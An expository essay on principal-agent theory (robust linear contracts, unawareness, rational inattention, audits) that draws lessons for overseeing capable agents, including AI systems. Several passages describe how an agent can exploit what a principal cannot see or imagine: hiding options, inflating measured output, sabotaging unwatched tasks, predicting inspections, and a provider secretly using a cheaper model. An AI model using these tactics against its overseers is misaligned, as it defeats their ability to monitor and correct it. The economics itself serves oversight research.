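Carroll's guarantee relies on output never falling below zero. Zero stands for the worst possible result, so the theorem allows for losses, but the principal has to know how large they can get.

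Suppose a bad method could leave the landowner up to 44 worse off than if nobody had farmed, perhaps by flooding her barn, and suppose she can see the damage. Carroll notes that the best contract then pays a share of everything above the worst possible result. Here the tenant would get five-twelfths of the harvest plus 44. He would receive about 18 for producing nothing and would lose this money as the damage mounted, so it works like a deposit that she has put up on his behalf. Her guarantee falls from 25 to 5. If the largest possible loss is L, the guarantee is

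(√(Y + L) − √c)² − L,

which is negative in this example once L exceeds 56.25. Beyond that point the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is not to hire him.

If she ignored the danger and kept paying him half of any harvest and nothing for a loss, he would have a reason to gamble. For example, a free crop could bring in 1,100 one year in twenty and do 44 of damage in every other year. He would earn 27.5 from it on average and prefer it to the known method, while she would lose 14.3 on average.

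A larger penalty doesn't help if the principal cannot impose it on the agent. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to stop using it. A very disruptive answer could do the user harm far greater than the value of their remaining interactions. The assistant can lose only those interactions, so penalising the disruptive answer more heavily does not change what it does.

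### Losses the principal does not measure

The guarantee also requires measured output to equal true output. Suppose the tenant has a way of farming that yields 120 at a cost of 20 but exhausts the soil, which takes 300 off the value of the land. The landowner will discover this only years later. Under the half share, he gets 40 from this method and 25 from the known one. She receives 60, more than the 50 from the known method, so the contract seems to be working better than she expected, but the loss in land value leaves her 240 worse off.

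Changing the share would not help, because exhausting the soil produces a larger harvest at a lower cost, so he would prefer it at any share. She could refuse to pay for suspiciously large harvests, but he might be able to exhaust the soil for a harvest of exactly 100, still at a cost of 20. In that case, no contract based on the harvest could make him prefer the known method, for the reason Hermalin and Katz gave.

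If unmeasured losses can be as large as H, every contract's guarantee falls by H, because the agent's pay doesn't depend on them. A possible loss of 44 reduced the principal's guarantee to 5 when she could see the loss and make the agent share it, but when she can't, her guarantee is 25 − 44 = −19.

Unknown actions are much more dangerous to the principal when some of their effects are hidden from her. A fixed share rewards the agent for increasing whatever she measures, and an agent who can influence what she sees can increase the measurement without benefiting her.

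### Agents who want something other than pay

The first step of Carroll's argument was that the agent never accepts less than the known action would give him. Real agents make mistakes, and *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies contracts for an agent who may choose something slightly worse for himself than his best option. Linear contracts are robust to such mistakes. Under a half share, a tenant who might forgo up to 5 lowers the landowner's guarantee by 5, from 25 to 20. Under a one-third share, each unit he forgoes could cost her two. A more capable agent would probably make fewer such mistakes.

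An agent who deliberately gives up pay to get something else is a bigger problem. The profit from carting tempted Adam Smith's sharecroppers to do this. Carroll allows for such private benefits as long as no action is worth more than B to the agent apart from his pay. The formulas then still hold with c + B in place of c. With B = 11, the landowner has to offer 60 per cent and her guarantee falls to 16. With B = 24, the share rises to 70 per cent and her guarantee falls to 9. Once B reaches 75, the whole surplus from the known method, no contract guarantees her anything. Carroll therefore warns that the model does not suit cases where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

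Sabotage can violate all three assumptions at once. The damage may be enormous, it may not show up in measured output, and the agent may want it for reasons unrelated to his pay. Under limited liability, the principal can at worst withhold what he would have earned. Under the half share, a tenant who abandons the known method gives up 25, so he will sabotage the farm if doing so is worth more than that to him. Raising his share to 90 per cent would give him 65 to lose, but it would guarantee the principal only about 7 even if sabotage were impossible.

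Carroll's theorem does not help the principal choose a contract under these conditions. AISI wants researchers to look for the best mechanism when reducing the chance of severe harm makes the agent less useful.

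## When the principal cannot imagine the agent's options

The landowner in Carroll's model did not know which farming methods her tenant had, but she could consider every method he might have, because each was only a cost and a pattern of harvests. A principal who is unaware of an option cannot consider every possibility in this way. Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, points out that someone who is uncertain about a thing knows that she doesn't know it, while someone who is unaware of it doesn't know even that. A house buyer who wonders whether the cellar floods can ask the seller, but she can't think to ask about radon, a radioactive gas that can seep up from the ground, if she has never heard of it.

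Economists usually represent ignorance with a list of possible states of the world, some of which the person cannot tell apart. Zhao recounts a proof by the economist Eddie Dekel and colleagues that such a list cannot represent unawareness. Suppose the buyer is unaware of radon. She cannot know that she is unaware of radon in particular, and this is true in every state on the list. In these models, a person knows whatever is true in every state, so she would know that she does not know she is unaware of radon. But she cannot have that thought without being aware of radon. Economists avoid this problem by giving the unaware person a less detailed description of the world, one that leaves out the question of radon entirely.

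### Choosing what to permit

Much of the work on unaware principals concerns delegation in which the principal does not pay for results and only decides which actions the agent may take. For example, a company may give its purchasing manager a list of approved products. Bengt Holmström began the study of this kind of delegation in the late 1970s.

Suppose a headteacher lets her IT manager buy a computer for each new job. The jobs' difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only he can tell how difficult a particular job is. For a job of difficulty s, she wants a computer of power s, but he likes fast machines and wants one of power s + 0.2. Each person's loss is the square of the difference in power between the computer he buys and the one that person wanted.

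If she chose one computer for every job, the best choice would be 0.5, and her average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If she let him buy anything, he would overshoot by 0.2 every time and her loss would be 0.04, so his knowledge reduces her loss by more than his bias adds to it.

She can do better still with a cap on power. The cap affects only demanding jobs, where it stops him from overshooting but also from using what he knows. The best cap equals the average power she wants on the jobs where it binds. A cap of 0.8 meets this condition because it binds when s is above 0.6, and the average power she wants on those jobs is 0.8.

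Below 0.6 he still overshoots her ideal by 0.2, which adds 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024 to her expected loss. Above 0.6 he buys 0.8, which misses her ideal by up to 0.2 in either direction. A miss that grows evenly from 0 to d adds d³/3, so these jobs add 2 × 0.2³/3, and her total is about 0.029. His loss comes only from the capped jobs, where he falls short of what he wants by up to 0.4, so it is 0.4³/3, or about 0.021.

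She would gain nothing by also striking out some computers below the cap. He would sometimes replace them with a weaker machine and sometimes with a stronger one, so he would still overshoot by 0.2 on average, but less predictably, and squared losses penalise the extra variation. (This can fail if some kinds of job are much more common than others.)

### Hiding the middle

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study an agent who also knows of actions that the principal has never heard of. The agent can reveal any of these actions before he learns what the job is. The principal fully understands whatever he reveals, then writes a list of permitted actions, which can include only actions she can name.

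Suppose the headteacher knows very little about computers. The IT manager shows her every model up to about 0.63 and every model from about 0.97 up, but doesn't mention the ones in between. She would like a cap of 0.8, but the nearest computers she knows of are 0.63 and 0.97. If she permits both, he will choose the 0.97 for jobs above 0.6. Those jobs need 0.8 on average, which is equally far from both machines, so she is just willing to permit the 0.97, and she permits nothing above it.

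If the gap extends a distance Δ on either side of 0.8, his expected loss is

[2Δ³ + (0.4 − Δ)³]/3.

The first term comes from jobs where his ideal computer lies in the gap, and the second from jobs where it lies above the new maximum. The total is smallest when 2Δ² = (0.4 − Δ)², which gives Δ = 0.4/(1 + √2), or about 0.166. His loss is then 0.007, a third of his loss under the cap.

Her total loss is about 0.036, compared with 0.029 if she had known about every computer. Jobs below 0.434, where he overshoots by 0.2, contribute 0.0174. Jobs between 0.434 and 0.6, for which he buys the 0.634 machine, contribute 0.0027. Jobs above 0.6, for which he buys the 0.966 machine, contribute 0.0163, and there he overshoots by up to 0.366.

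The agent benefits from hiding computers even though he loses some he would sometimes have wanted. He loses almost nothing by giving up the first few, because one nearly as good stays on the list, while a higher maximum helps him on every demanding job. Auster and Pavoni prove under fairly general conditions that the agent will hide something if the principal is unaware of the action that would have been her cap.

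If she knows of a computer at 0.8, he can't raise the maximum, so he shows her everything to have the full choice below it. If the nearest computer she knows of is at 0.75, he can hide only the computers between 0.75 and 0.85. The number of computers she knows of matters much less than whether one is near the cap.

A real headteacher could also write "any computer under £900", which would permit machines she had never heard of. Auster and Pavoni rule this out by assuming she has to name each action, and they say that an indirect description could help or hurt her. They note that a principal who could describe every possible action, and was unsure only which ones were available, would leave no gaps in her list. Their result therefore suits options that differ in ways she could not have put into a rule. A price limit would protect the headteacher if she could lose only money, but not if some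 cheap computers were bad for her in ways she hadn't thought of.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A principal who knows every possible action can get the same result by listing what she permits or what she forbids. If she is unaware of some actions, the choice matters a great deal, because a list of forbidden actions permits everything she has not thought of. Auster and Pavoni point out that under such a list the agent has no reason to tell her about those actions, since she might forbid them.

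In the computer example the harm would be small, because the worst the agent can do is buy a machine that is too powerful. But one model might send pupils' records to its manufacturer, and a headteacher who has never imagined this will not forbid it. A list of permitted models excludes that model, but it also excludes good models she doesn't know about.

### Letting the agent propose something new

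She can recover some of those good models with a clause that lets the agent propose a new action once he has seen the job. Suppose he has hidden the models between 0.63 and 0.97, then sees a job for which he wants the 0.85 model and proposes it. The headteacher has only just heard of this model and does not know that he could have proposed 0.84 or 0.86 instead. She infers only that he prefers it to everything on her list, which would be true for any job between about 0.54 and 0.71. Averaged over those jobs, the new model is better for her than what he would otherwise buy, so she agrees. If she had known the whole range, she would have worked out that the job needs 0.65 and wanted a weaker machine.

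In this case she is right to agree, because he would otherwise have bought the 0.97 model. She would also agree if he proposed 0.70, which would be a mistake, because the job would need only 0.50 and he would otherwise have bought the 0.63 model. But she gains more from the good proposals than she loses from the bad ones. With the same models hidden, the clause lowers her loss from 0.036 to 0.033 and his from 0.007 to 0.004. Her coarse inference helps both of them, because he can propose exactly what he wants without her working out the job from his proposal and insisting on something weaker.

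But the clause also changes what he hides. He no longer gives up the models he hides, since he can propose them later, so he hides whatever will get him the highest maximum. If she knows of nothing between 0.4 and 1.2, he hides that whole range, she permits the 1.2, and he buys whatever he likes.

| Arrangement | Headteacher's loss | IT manager's loss |
|---|---|---|
| She picks one computer for all jobs | 0.083 | 0.123 |
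| He buys whatever he likes | 0.040 | 0 |
| She knows every model and sets a cap of 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| He hides 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| He hides 0.63 to 0.97 and can propose models later | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| He hides 0.4 to 1.2 and can propose models later | 0.040 | 0 |

Under Auster and Pavoni's formula, the clause makes her better off only if she initially knows of a model within about 0.24 of the cap. It therefore helps fairly well-informed principals and harms those who know least.

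### Evidence from Italian investors

In a companion paper, *Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation*, Auster and Pavoni (2022) looked for this pattern among people buying financial products. They surveyed 1,362 Italian retail investors online about purchases made between 2007 and 2017, and scored each investor's financial knowledge with 17 questions. Investors whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher rated the products they were offered as about a quarter of a standard deviation less extreme. Controlling for wealth, education, attitude to risk and the type of product bought barely changed this figure. More knowledgeable investors also reported a wider choice and bought products that were less risky and easier to turn back into cash.

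These answers fit the theory but do not show that advisers hid anything, because nobody observed what the advisers knew and left out. The knowledge score also partly reflects how actively people searched the market, and people who search more see more products whatever their adviser does. One of the two questions about extremeness asked whether the investor would have liked to see more products of intermediate risk. Investors entirely unaware of such products would be unlikely to say yes, but this would tend to weaken the pattern rather than create it.

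The model also suggests two remedies. Advisers hide less if an investor may be talking to a second adviser and will choose whichever one shows her more. Publicising a single product close to the cap would also be enough to make advisers reveal the rest, so a regulator need not teach investors about the whole market.

### Unforeseen costs and unforeseen conditions

The principal may also be unaware of things other than actions. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who hasn't thought of everything that affects her supplier's costs. In a simplified version, a building job is worth 20 to her, and she thinks it will cost the builder either 8 or 10, with equal probability. She offers 10 because she thinks the builder is too likely to reject 8.

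A builder whose cost is 13 will tell her that costs can be that high, since otherwise they have no deal. Builders with costs of 8 and 10 are also glad for her to know this. If she then thinks all three costs equally likely, she will offer 13 to everyone. But a builder whose cost is 5 won't tell her that costs can be that low, because it could only lead her to offer less. He keeps the difference between her offer and his cost.

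Francetich and Schipper find the same asymmetry in their full model. When the buyer is unaware only of high costs, all the high-cost suppliers want to tell her about them. When she is unaware only of low costs, no supplier tells her. A principal of this kind finds out when agents are less capable than she imagined, but not when they are more capable. She also can't learn from their silence, because she doesn't know there is something to mention. A car buyer, for example, will be suspicious of a seller who doesn't mention an accident record only if she knows that cars can have them.

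In Lei and Zhao's *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (2021), an investor knows every investment her adviser could make but has not imagined all the economic conditions that could arise. She may never have thought of a boom, for example. She forbids the moderately aggressive investments that would tempt him, but doesn't bother to forbid the very aggressive ones, because he would have no reason to choose them in any conditions she can imagine. If a boom comes, he is free to choose them. The fewer conditions she can imagine, the more she tends to permit and the less he tells her. This depends on her permitting anything she thinks he would never choose, so a more cautious investor would be safer.

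Economists more often model the agent as the unaware party, as von Thadden and Zhao (2012) do in *Incentives for Unaware Agents*. In Zhao's earlier paper on moral hazard, either party can be unaware, and the principal can be wrong about what the agent is aware of. The principal then bases the agent's pay on that mistaken belief.

### Paying to find out

A principal who suspects that she is missing something can spend time thinking before she signs. In Tirole's (2009) *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, a buyer and a seller know of one design and know that it may be the wrong one. Each can put effort into looking for alternatives, but they leave the contract incomplete because thinking of everything would take more effort than it is worth.

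The headteacher would gain about 0.007 by thinking of the 0.8 model, because the IT manager would then show her everything. But a fully unaware principal can't decide how long to spend looking for such a model because, unlike Tirole's buyer, she doesn't suspect that one exists.

The principal can instead give the agent an incentive to reveal options she doesn't know about. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2023) describes a scheme in which she first proposes a contract based on what she knows. The agent can then reveal something new, and she can propose a replacement, which takes effect only if he accepts it. They continue until he rejects a proposal or reveals nothing new.

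Piermont's example is an investor who doesn't realise that exchange rates vary. The best contract she can write gives her 3 on average and her broker 2. If he told her that exchange rates vary, she would write a contract that gave her 5 and him 1, so he says nothing. If he can veto the new contract, she has to leave him with at least 2, and the best contract that does so gives her 4 and him 3. (Piermont names a different contract here, but by his payoff table it would give her only 2.) She gains 1 from what the broker tells her, and would have gained 2 if she had known it already.

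Piermont proves that every arrangement that gets the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to one of this kind, so a principal who can't credibly promise the veto can't count on hearing everything. The scheme doesn't require her to guess what she is missing, but Piermont assumes that nothing the expert reveals will change the value of the contracts she already understood. Without that assumption, the expert could reveal that her current contract was ruinous and then use the veto to hold her to it.

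With several agents, the principal can reward whoever brings up something the others have missed. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025) describes such a scheme, which reaches the best outcome, given everything that any participant knows, in at most three stages. But the participants have to pay for one another's revelations. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) notes that someone who suspects she is unaware of something might refuse to take part, for fear of a payment she cannot foresee.

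### Do these models only return their assumptions?

Carlier and Davidson doubted that we could learn much about AI from models of unawareness. The economists they spoke to thought that the models' conclusions follow almost immediately from their assumptions. In one model they mentioned, an employer is unaware that her employee can raise his short-run performance at the expense of her future profits. He does so, and she is worse off. Carlier and Davidson added that people disagree mainly about whether AI developers will overlook a catastrophic action, and the model has to assume that they will. We also don't know which actions a superintelligent system could take.

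Hanson replied that real employers are unaware of many things. If ordinary models failed to explain many real agency problems for that reason, economists could improve them by adding unawareness. He also pointed out that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions. He thought anyone who considered unawareness so important should either build models that include it or explain why AI was a special case. One of the two answered that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would make AI a special case.

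Auster and Pavoni's result is a good answer to the complaint that these models are uninformative, because its conclusions are surprising and a principal can act on them. Few people would guess, knowing only that the headteacher knows little about computers, that the IT manager will show her the extremes and hide the middle. Nor would they expect that her knowing about one computer could get him to reveal all the others, or that letting him propose new computer models could leave her worse off.

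The result does not help estimate how likely people are to overlook a catastrophic action. Surveys can measure unawareness of things that are already known. Auster and Pavoni cite one from the 1990s in which only about half of Italian households had heard of mutual funds. But nobody can survey people about actions that no one has thought of. The harm in the model is also mild. Hiding leaves the headteacher 0.007 worse off, and she still does better than if she had set no cap. This is because the agent's bias is small and she understands every model he shows her.

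### An agent whose awareness keeps growing

Suppose the IT manager eventually knows of every computer that anyone could build. This knowledge makes little difference if the headteacher uses a list of permitted models and doesn't let him propose others later. Even if she starts out knowing of nothing near the cap, he hides only the models between 0.63 and 0.97, because a wider gap would lose him more than he would gain from the higher maximum. Her loss stays at 0.036.

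The principal is also protected more generally because, whatever the agent reveals, she can still permit exactly what she would have permitted without it. On average, she does at least as well as she could with the options she knew at the start, however many he is hiding. She may miss more and more opportunities, but he can't use his secret options against her. If she instead lists forbidden actions, he can use each new option as soon as he discovers it, and nothing limits the damage.

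This protection works only if the principal understands what the agent shows her and can stop him from doing anything that isn't on the list. A more capable agent may be better at making a harmful option look harmless and at acting outside the list without being stopped.

The IT manager may not even need to break the rules. In Auster and Pavoni's model, an action has no further details, but permission to buy a particular laptop doesn't settle who he buys it from or what software he installs on it. As he learns more ways to carry out each permitted action, the headteacher ends up permitting things she has never thought of, just as she would if she had only listed forbidden actions. She could write more detailed permissions, but they would cover only the details she can imagine.

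## When the principal cannot attend to everything

The headteacher could not make rules about computers she had never heard of. A principal who knows about every option may still lack the time to review all the evidence she has. A call centre can record every conversation, for example, but its manager cannot listen to them all.

Economists model such a principal with rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims developed around 2000. She can look at anything, but the information she uses has a price, so she decides how much is worth reading. The usual measure of that information is the mutual information between the evidence o and her decision a, which is the average value of

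log₂[p(a, o)/(p(a)p(o))].

Suppose a manager wants to give a bonus to the better half of her staff. She uses one bit of information per person if she always picks correctly, and none if she tosses a coin. If she skims the files and gets one person in ten wrong, she uses about 0.53 bits per person, so tolerating a few mistakes nearly halves the information she needs. She makes these mistakes to save effort, whereas a biased principal would misjudge even files she had read in full.

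### Why a few ratings are enough

In *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, Li and Yang (2020) let the principal decide how to sort an agent's performance data into categories and what to pay for each. Her costs are the expected wage plus a monitoring cost that rises with the information in the categories. The agent dislikes risk and either works or shirks.

A piece of data matters only for how strongly it indicates that the agent worked. Li and Yang measure this strength by z = 1 − p₀/p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the data when the agent works and p₀ is its probability when he doesn't. Two call recordings with the same z should get the same rating, even if one shows a patient employee and the other a quick one, because telling them apart takes attention and does nothing for incentives. The best rating categories are therefore bands of z, with higher pay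 for higher bands. Holmström's advice to use every informative signal still holds, but many different signals get the same rating.

In Li and Yang's main example, the agent values a wage w at √w, and z is spread evenly between −½ and ½ when he works. Suppose working reduces his utility by 1. With two ratings, the principal should set the cutoff at z = 1/6 and pay 81 above it and nothing below. The agent reaches the higher rating a third of the time if he works and two-ninths of the time if he doesn't, and the difference is just enough to motivate him. His expected pay when he works is 27.

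With N ratings, their cutoffs imply an expected wage of

6(2N − 1)²/(N(N − 1)).

This is 25 for three ratings and 24.5 for four, and it approaches 24 as the number of ratings grows. A third rating saves the principal 2, and a fourth saves another 0.5. She should stop at three if the attention each extra rating takes is worth 1 to her, and at two if it is worth 3.

Li and Yang show that high enough monitoring costs can also make it better to evaluate employees as a group than individually. Rating two employees separately as good or bad produces four combinations, while a single judgement about the team, or about which of the two did better, needs only two categories. Li and Yang also cite survey evidence that firms with poor access to information technology rely more on group evaluation.

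Two pay levels also do well when the principal has a great deal of data. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study how fast her costs fall, as data grows, towards what they would be if she could see the agent's action. Costs fall at the same exponential rate under the best two-level contract as under the best contract of any kind, provided she sets a lenient pass mark. They fall much more slowly under linear contracts. This doesn't contradict Carroll, because the principal here knows every action available to the agent and what data each tends to produce.

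How quickly additional checks bring the principal close to full observation depends on the deviation that is hardest to detect. A more capable agent can slow this progress by finding a shortcut that passes more of the checks. Suppose real work passes each of many independent checks 90 per cent of the time. If the agent replaces a shortcut that passes 30 per cent of the time with one that passes 80 per cent, the principal needs more than twenty times as many checks to get equally close to full observation.

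### Simulating an inattentive principal

Problems with several agents and several periods quickly become too hard to solve on paper. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error.

The first model has one manager and one employee. The manager chooses the average payment for each level of output and how much the payment varies around that average. The variation represents her uncertainty about what the employee produced. Each bit of information about output that the payment carries requires her attention, which lowers her payoff. The employee then chooses his effort, and output matches it 70 per cent of the time.

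As attention became harder for the manager, she offered a flatter pay schedule and her profit fell. The employee often gained from her inattention, but only up to a point, because a manager who ignores everything does best by paying him nothing.

Mu and colleagues also varied how reliably the employee chose the effort that was best for himself. The manager attended more closely to an employee who chose more reliably, because he responded more to incentives. With such an employee, her profit also fell more slowly as attention costs rose, so in this respect a more capable agent is easier to manage.

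In the second simulation, a manager set wages for four employees over five periods. Each employee had one of five ability levels, which the manager couldn't see. An employee's output was his hours multiplied by the sum of his ability and effort. The manager could see hours and the team's total output for free, but had to pay for information about each person's output and effort. Mu and colleagues raised the cost of attending to individual output from 0 to 6 and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

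When individual output was hard to observe, the manager paid wages that were higher on average and varied less between employees. Underpaying an able employee, who would then work fewer hours, seems to have been a worse mistake than overpaying a weak one. The manager's profit fell and the employees' average welfare rose, although the most able employees were worse off.

Inattention to effort had the opposite effect. Effort earned an employee nothing in the current period, but if the manager couldn't tell it from ability, it could raise his next wage. The less able worked harder to look able, and the more able worked harder to stay ahead. Wages hardly changed, so the manager got the extra output almost for free. (This effect disappeared when individual output was also costly to observe.)

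The manager would have profited by ignoring effort altogether, but during any one run she gained by looking at it. These results come from simulated employees with particular preferences, so their size is weak evidence about real firms. But they show that the harm from inattention depends on what the principal overlooks. When the manager ignored effort, the employees could impress her only by producing more, which was what she wanted.

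### Effort moves to the measured task

An agent can often impress a principal by neglecting other things she wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

Their model explains why a homeowner might offer a builder no bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are a great nuisance and easy to measure. Suppose the builder is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care, so he divides them as the homeowner asks. Once she pays for speed, he earns more from an hour spent on speed than on care, so he spends none on care. If a careless job is worthless to her, any bonus makes her worse off, even if the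 builder doesn't mind risk. When tasks compete less directly for effort, some reward for the measured task can be worthwhile, and when work on one task helps with the other, the reward should be larger.

The principal can also split the work, paying one person for performance on the tasks she can measure and another a fixed wage for the rest. Another remedy is to restrict what the agent does with his time. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict tighter restrictions for a salaried bureaucrat than for a salesman on commission, because the commission already gives the salesman a reason to work.

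The fixed wage works only if the agent will do some work without a bonus and has no strong preference about which work. Greater skill alone wouldn't change this. But an agent who wants something from the unmeasured task, as Smith's sharecroppers wanted the use of the cattle, will not simply follow instructions.

### Choosing what to watch

Holmstrom and Milgrom treat the tasks the principal can measure as given. In Gil and Mondria's *Managerial Attention Allocation in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2008), the principal chooses how to divide a fixed amount of attention between two tasks. The more closely she watches a task, the more accurately she measures effort on it and the more strongly she should reward that effort.

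Suppose the tasks are identical, effort e on either produces e and costs the agent e²/2, and his aversion to risk is 1. If she gives a task attention k and her measurement error has variance 1/k², the best contract creates a surplus of

k²/(2(k² + 1))

from that task. With one unit of attention in total, splitting it equally yields 0.20 and spending it all on one task yields 0.25. She should therefore ignore the other task and offer no reward for it, even though it is equally valuable.

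This happens because attention has increasing returns here, since doubling it cuts the variance to a quarter. Checking long calculations can be like this, because half an hour on each of two may reveal less than an hour on one. An equal split would be better if the variance were 1/k (0.33 against 0.25), or if she had four units of attention (0.80 against 0.47). Gil and Mondria find that she should always split her attention equally if each task is worthless without the other, and that she would offer some reward for both tasks if she could measure the ignored one at least roughly without attending to it.

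In Li and Yang's model, the principal insists on effort in both tasks and should focus her attention on the one the agent is more tempted to neglect. Their example is a cashier who has to scan items and be warm to customers. If better scanners make slow scanning easy to spot, the cashier will be less inclined to neglect scanning, so the manager should shift her attention to customer feedback.

Managers may not follow this advice. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that in complex environments, managers direct their attention in ways that amplify small differences in their expertise. A principal who mostly watches the tasks she understands will leave unwatched the ones where the agent is furthest ahead of her.

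### Attention that confirms expectations

The principal can also choose what to watch based on whom she expects to do well. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022), she has to promote one of two equally able employees, Michael and Wendy. In the paper's numerical example, an employee proves productive 80 per cent of the time after working hard and 60 per cent otherwise. She expects Michael to work hard and Wendy not to.

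At an attention cost of 0.3, the principal does best by looking mainly for signs that Wendy is clearly better. She promotes Michael 98 per cent of the time when he is more productive, 74 per cent of the time when they are equally productive and 9 per cent of the time when Wendy is more productive. She reads much less this way, and the person she promotes is productive 90 per cent of the time, only slightly below the 92 per cent she would achieve with no attention cost.

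But it weakens Wendy's incentive. Working hard would raise her chance of promotion by about 6 percentage points, while slacking would lower Michael's by about 10. (Echenique and Li give 8 points for Wendy, but their own promotion probabilities imply 6.) If each of them dislikes hard work as much as an 8-point drop in the chance of promotion, Michael works hard and Wendy doesn't. The principal's expectation is then correct, so nothing she reads would lead her to revise it. If both had worked hard and she could compare them without effort, she would have promoted someone productive 96 per cent of the time.

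Echenique and Li find that unequal treatment arises only when attending to employees is moderately difficult for the principal. Both employees work hard when it is easy, and neither does when it is very difficult. Making it somewhat easier can therefore create or end unequal treatment.

### An agent who learns what she is watching

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to repair her roof and rewire her house. Each job costs him 6 and is worth 50 to her. She has time to inspect only one, and is equally likely to choose either. As before, a job he has done passes inspection 90 per cent of the time, and one he has skipped passes 30 per cent of the time. She pays him only if the job she inspects passes.

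If the builder has no idea which job she will inspect, a wage of 20 makes him do both. Her profit is 82, the same as if she had had time to inspect both jobs and paid 10 for each pass.

A more capable builder might work out from her questions or her profession which job she will inspect. The table shows what happens as his guesses improve, if she knows how accurate they are and sets the most profitable wage.

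| How often he guesses right | Wage for a pass | Jobs done | Builder's rent | Homeowner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | Both | 6 | 82 |
| 75% | 40 | Both | 24 | 64 |
| 90% | 11.1 | One | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| 100% | 10 | One | 3 | 41 |

If the agent is right 75 per cent of the time about which job the principal will inspect, she has to double the wage to make it worth his while to do the job he expects her not to inspect. Once he is right more than about 85 per cent of the time, she gives up on one job. At 90 per cent, for example, she would have to pay 100 to get both done, which would leave her a profit of only 10. If he always knows which job she will inspect and she doesn't realise it, she still pays 20, but he does only that job and her profit is 32.

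This loss is different from the loss caused by coarse pay. In Li and Yang's example, using two ratings instead of unlimited ratings raises expected pay by an eighth, from 24 to 27. If the agent learned to make skipped work look more like real work, so that z ranged only from −¼ to ¼, expected pay would be 96 with unlimited ratings and 108 with two. The principal would pay far more because her evidence was worse, but coarse ratings would still add only an eighth. If the work became too expensive, she could stop buying it and lose only the profit she would have made.

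An agent with fine control over his results could exploit a coarse rating by doing just enough to reach the cutoff. But the principal would still get work of that standard, as long as the rating reflected what she wanted.

The agent may do something worse than nothing on a task the principal doesn't watch. Suppose the homeowner always inspects the roof, and the builder knows how to strip the old copper from the walls and sell it, leaving a fire hazard. Her profit falls from 41 to 11 if the hazard costs her 30, and she loses 59 if it costs her 100. Paying more for a sound roof would not help. She could inspect the wiring instead if she knew about the copper, but a builder with enough options might be able to do as much harm on the roof.

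Gil and Mondria's case for ignoring a task therefore depends on the agent being unable to do anything worse on that task than neglect it. In the example with one unit of attention, concentrating on one task gained the principal only 0.05. If the agent could do more than 0.05 of damage on the other task, and half the principal's attention were enough to prevent damage on either task, she should split her attention between them.

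## How often to check, and what checking achieves

The homeowner had time for only one inspection and had to choose where to use it. Other principals can buy as many checks as they like, but have to decide how many are worth paying for. Economists call such a check an audit. It costs the principal something and might not reveal a violation.

Suppose a shop owner buys olive oil by the barrel from a supplier who can dilute it with cheaper oil. He gains 10 from each barrel he dilutes and loses 100 for each one she catches. If she tests a share a of the barrels, and a test catches a diluted barrel with probability d, he has no reason to dilute as long as

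a × d × 100 ≥ 10.

If a test catches a diluted barrel half the time, she can deter him by testing only a fifth of what he delivers. If he learns to blend the oils so well that a test catches only one diluted barrel in twenty, he dilutes every barrel even if she tests them all, because he expects to lose only 5 on each for a gain of 10. To deter him she would have to raise the penalty to 200 and test every barrel, or raise it to 1,000 and test a fifth of them, and he may not have that much to lose.

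### When the principal can commit to auditing

This calculation assumes that the shop owner keeps testing a fifth of the barrels even though every one she tests is pure. The usual source for models with this kind of commitment is Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (1979). In his model, only the owner of some wealth knows how much there is unless someone pays to verify it, and the contract specifies in advance when that will happen. Townsend offered this as one explanation for simple debt, since a lender who expects a fixed repayment needs to examine the borrower's books only when the borrower says he can't pay.

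A principal who can commit to an audit policy always benefits from larger penalties, because she can then audit less. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves this for people who claim benefits or credit, even if they respond to her audits in the way that is worst for her. In one example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. Auditing a claim costs the principal 1, and anyone she catches falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. Everyone is honest if she audits slightly more than a quarter of the claims for 2, and her payoff is nearly 1.9 per applicant. If she audits slightly less than a quarter, everyone who qualifies for only 1 lies and her payoff falls to about 0.25.

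Because the drop is so sudden, a small mistake about the agent's ability can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a lie. Suppose the principal believes this and audits 26 per cent of the claims for 2, but her audits miss one lie in ten. The agent then gains by lying, and her payoff is about 0.2 instead of the 1.87 she expected.

A principal who can't impose penalties can offer large rewards for work that passes an audit. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a client who pays an AI company to answer questions and can't see whether it has secretly used a cheaper model. In the paper's simplest example, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the client, but she can recognise it only by paying 1 for an inspection. If she inspects every time, she pays 2 in total for the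 work and the inspection, so she gains nothing.

She can do much better by inspecting one job in a hundred and paying 100 if it is good. The provider still expects 1 on average for good work, inspections cost her an average of 0.01 per job, and she keeps 0.99. Saig and colleagues show that she can bring the cost of inspection as close to zero as she likes by inspecting even less often and paying even more each time. They consider such contracts impractical because no real client could afford the payments and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse.

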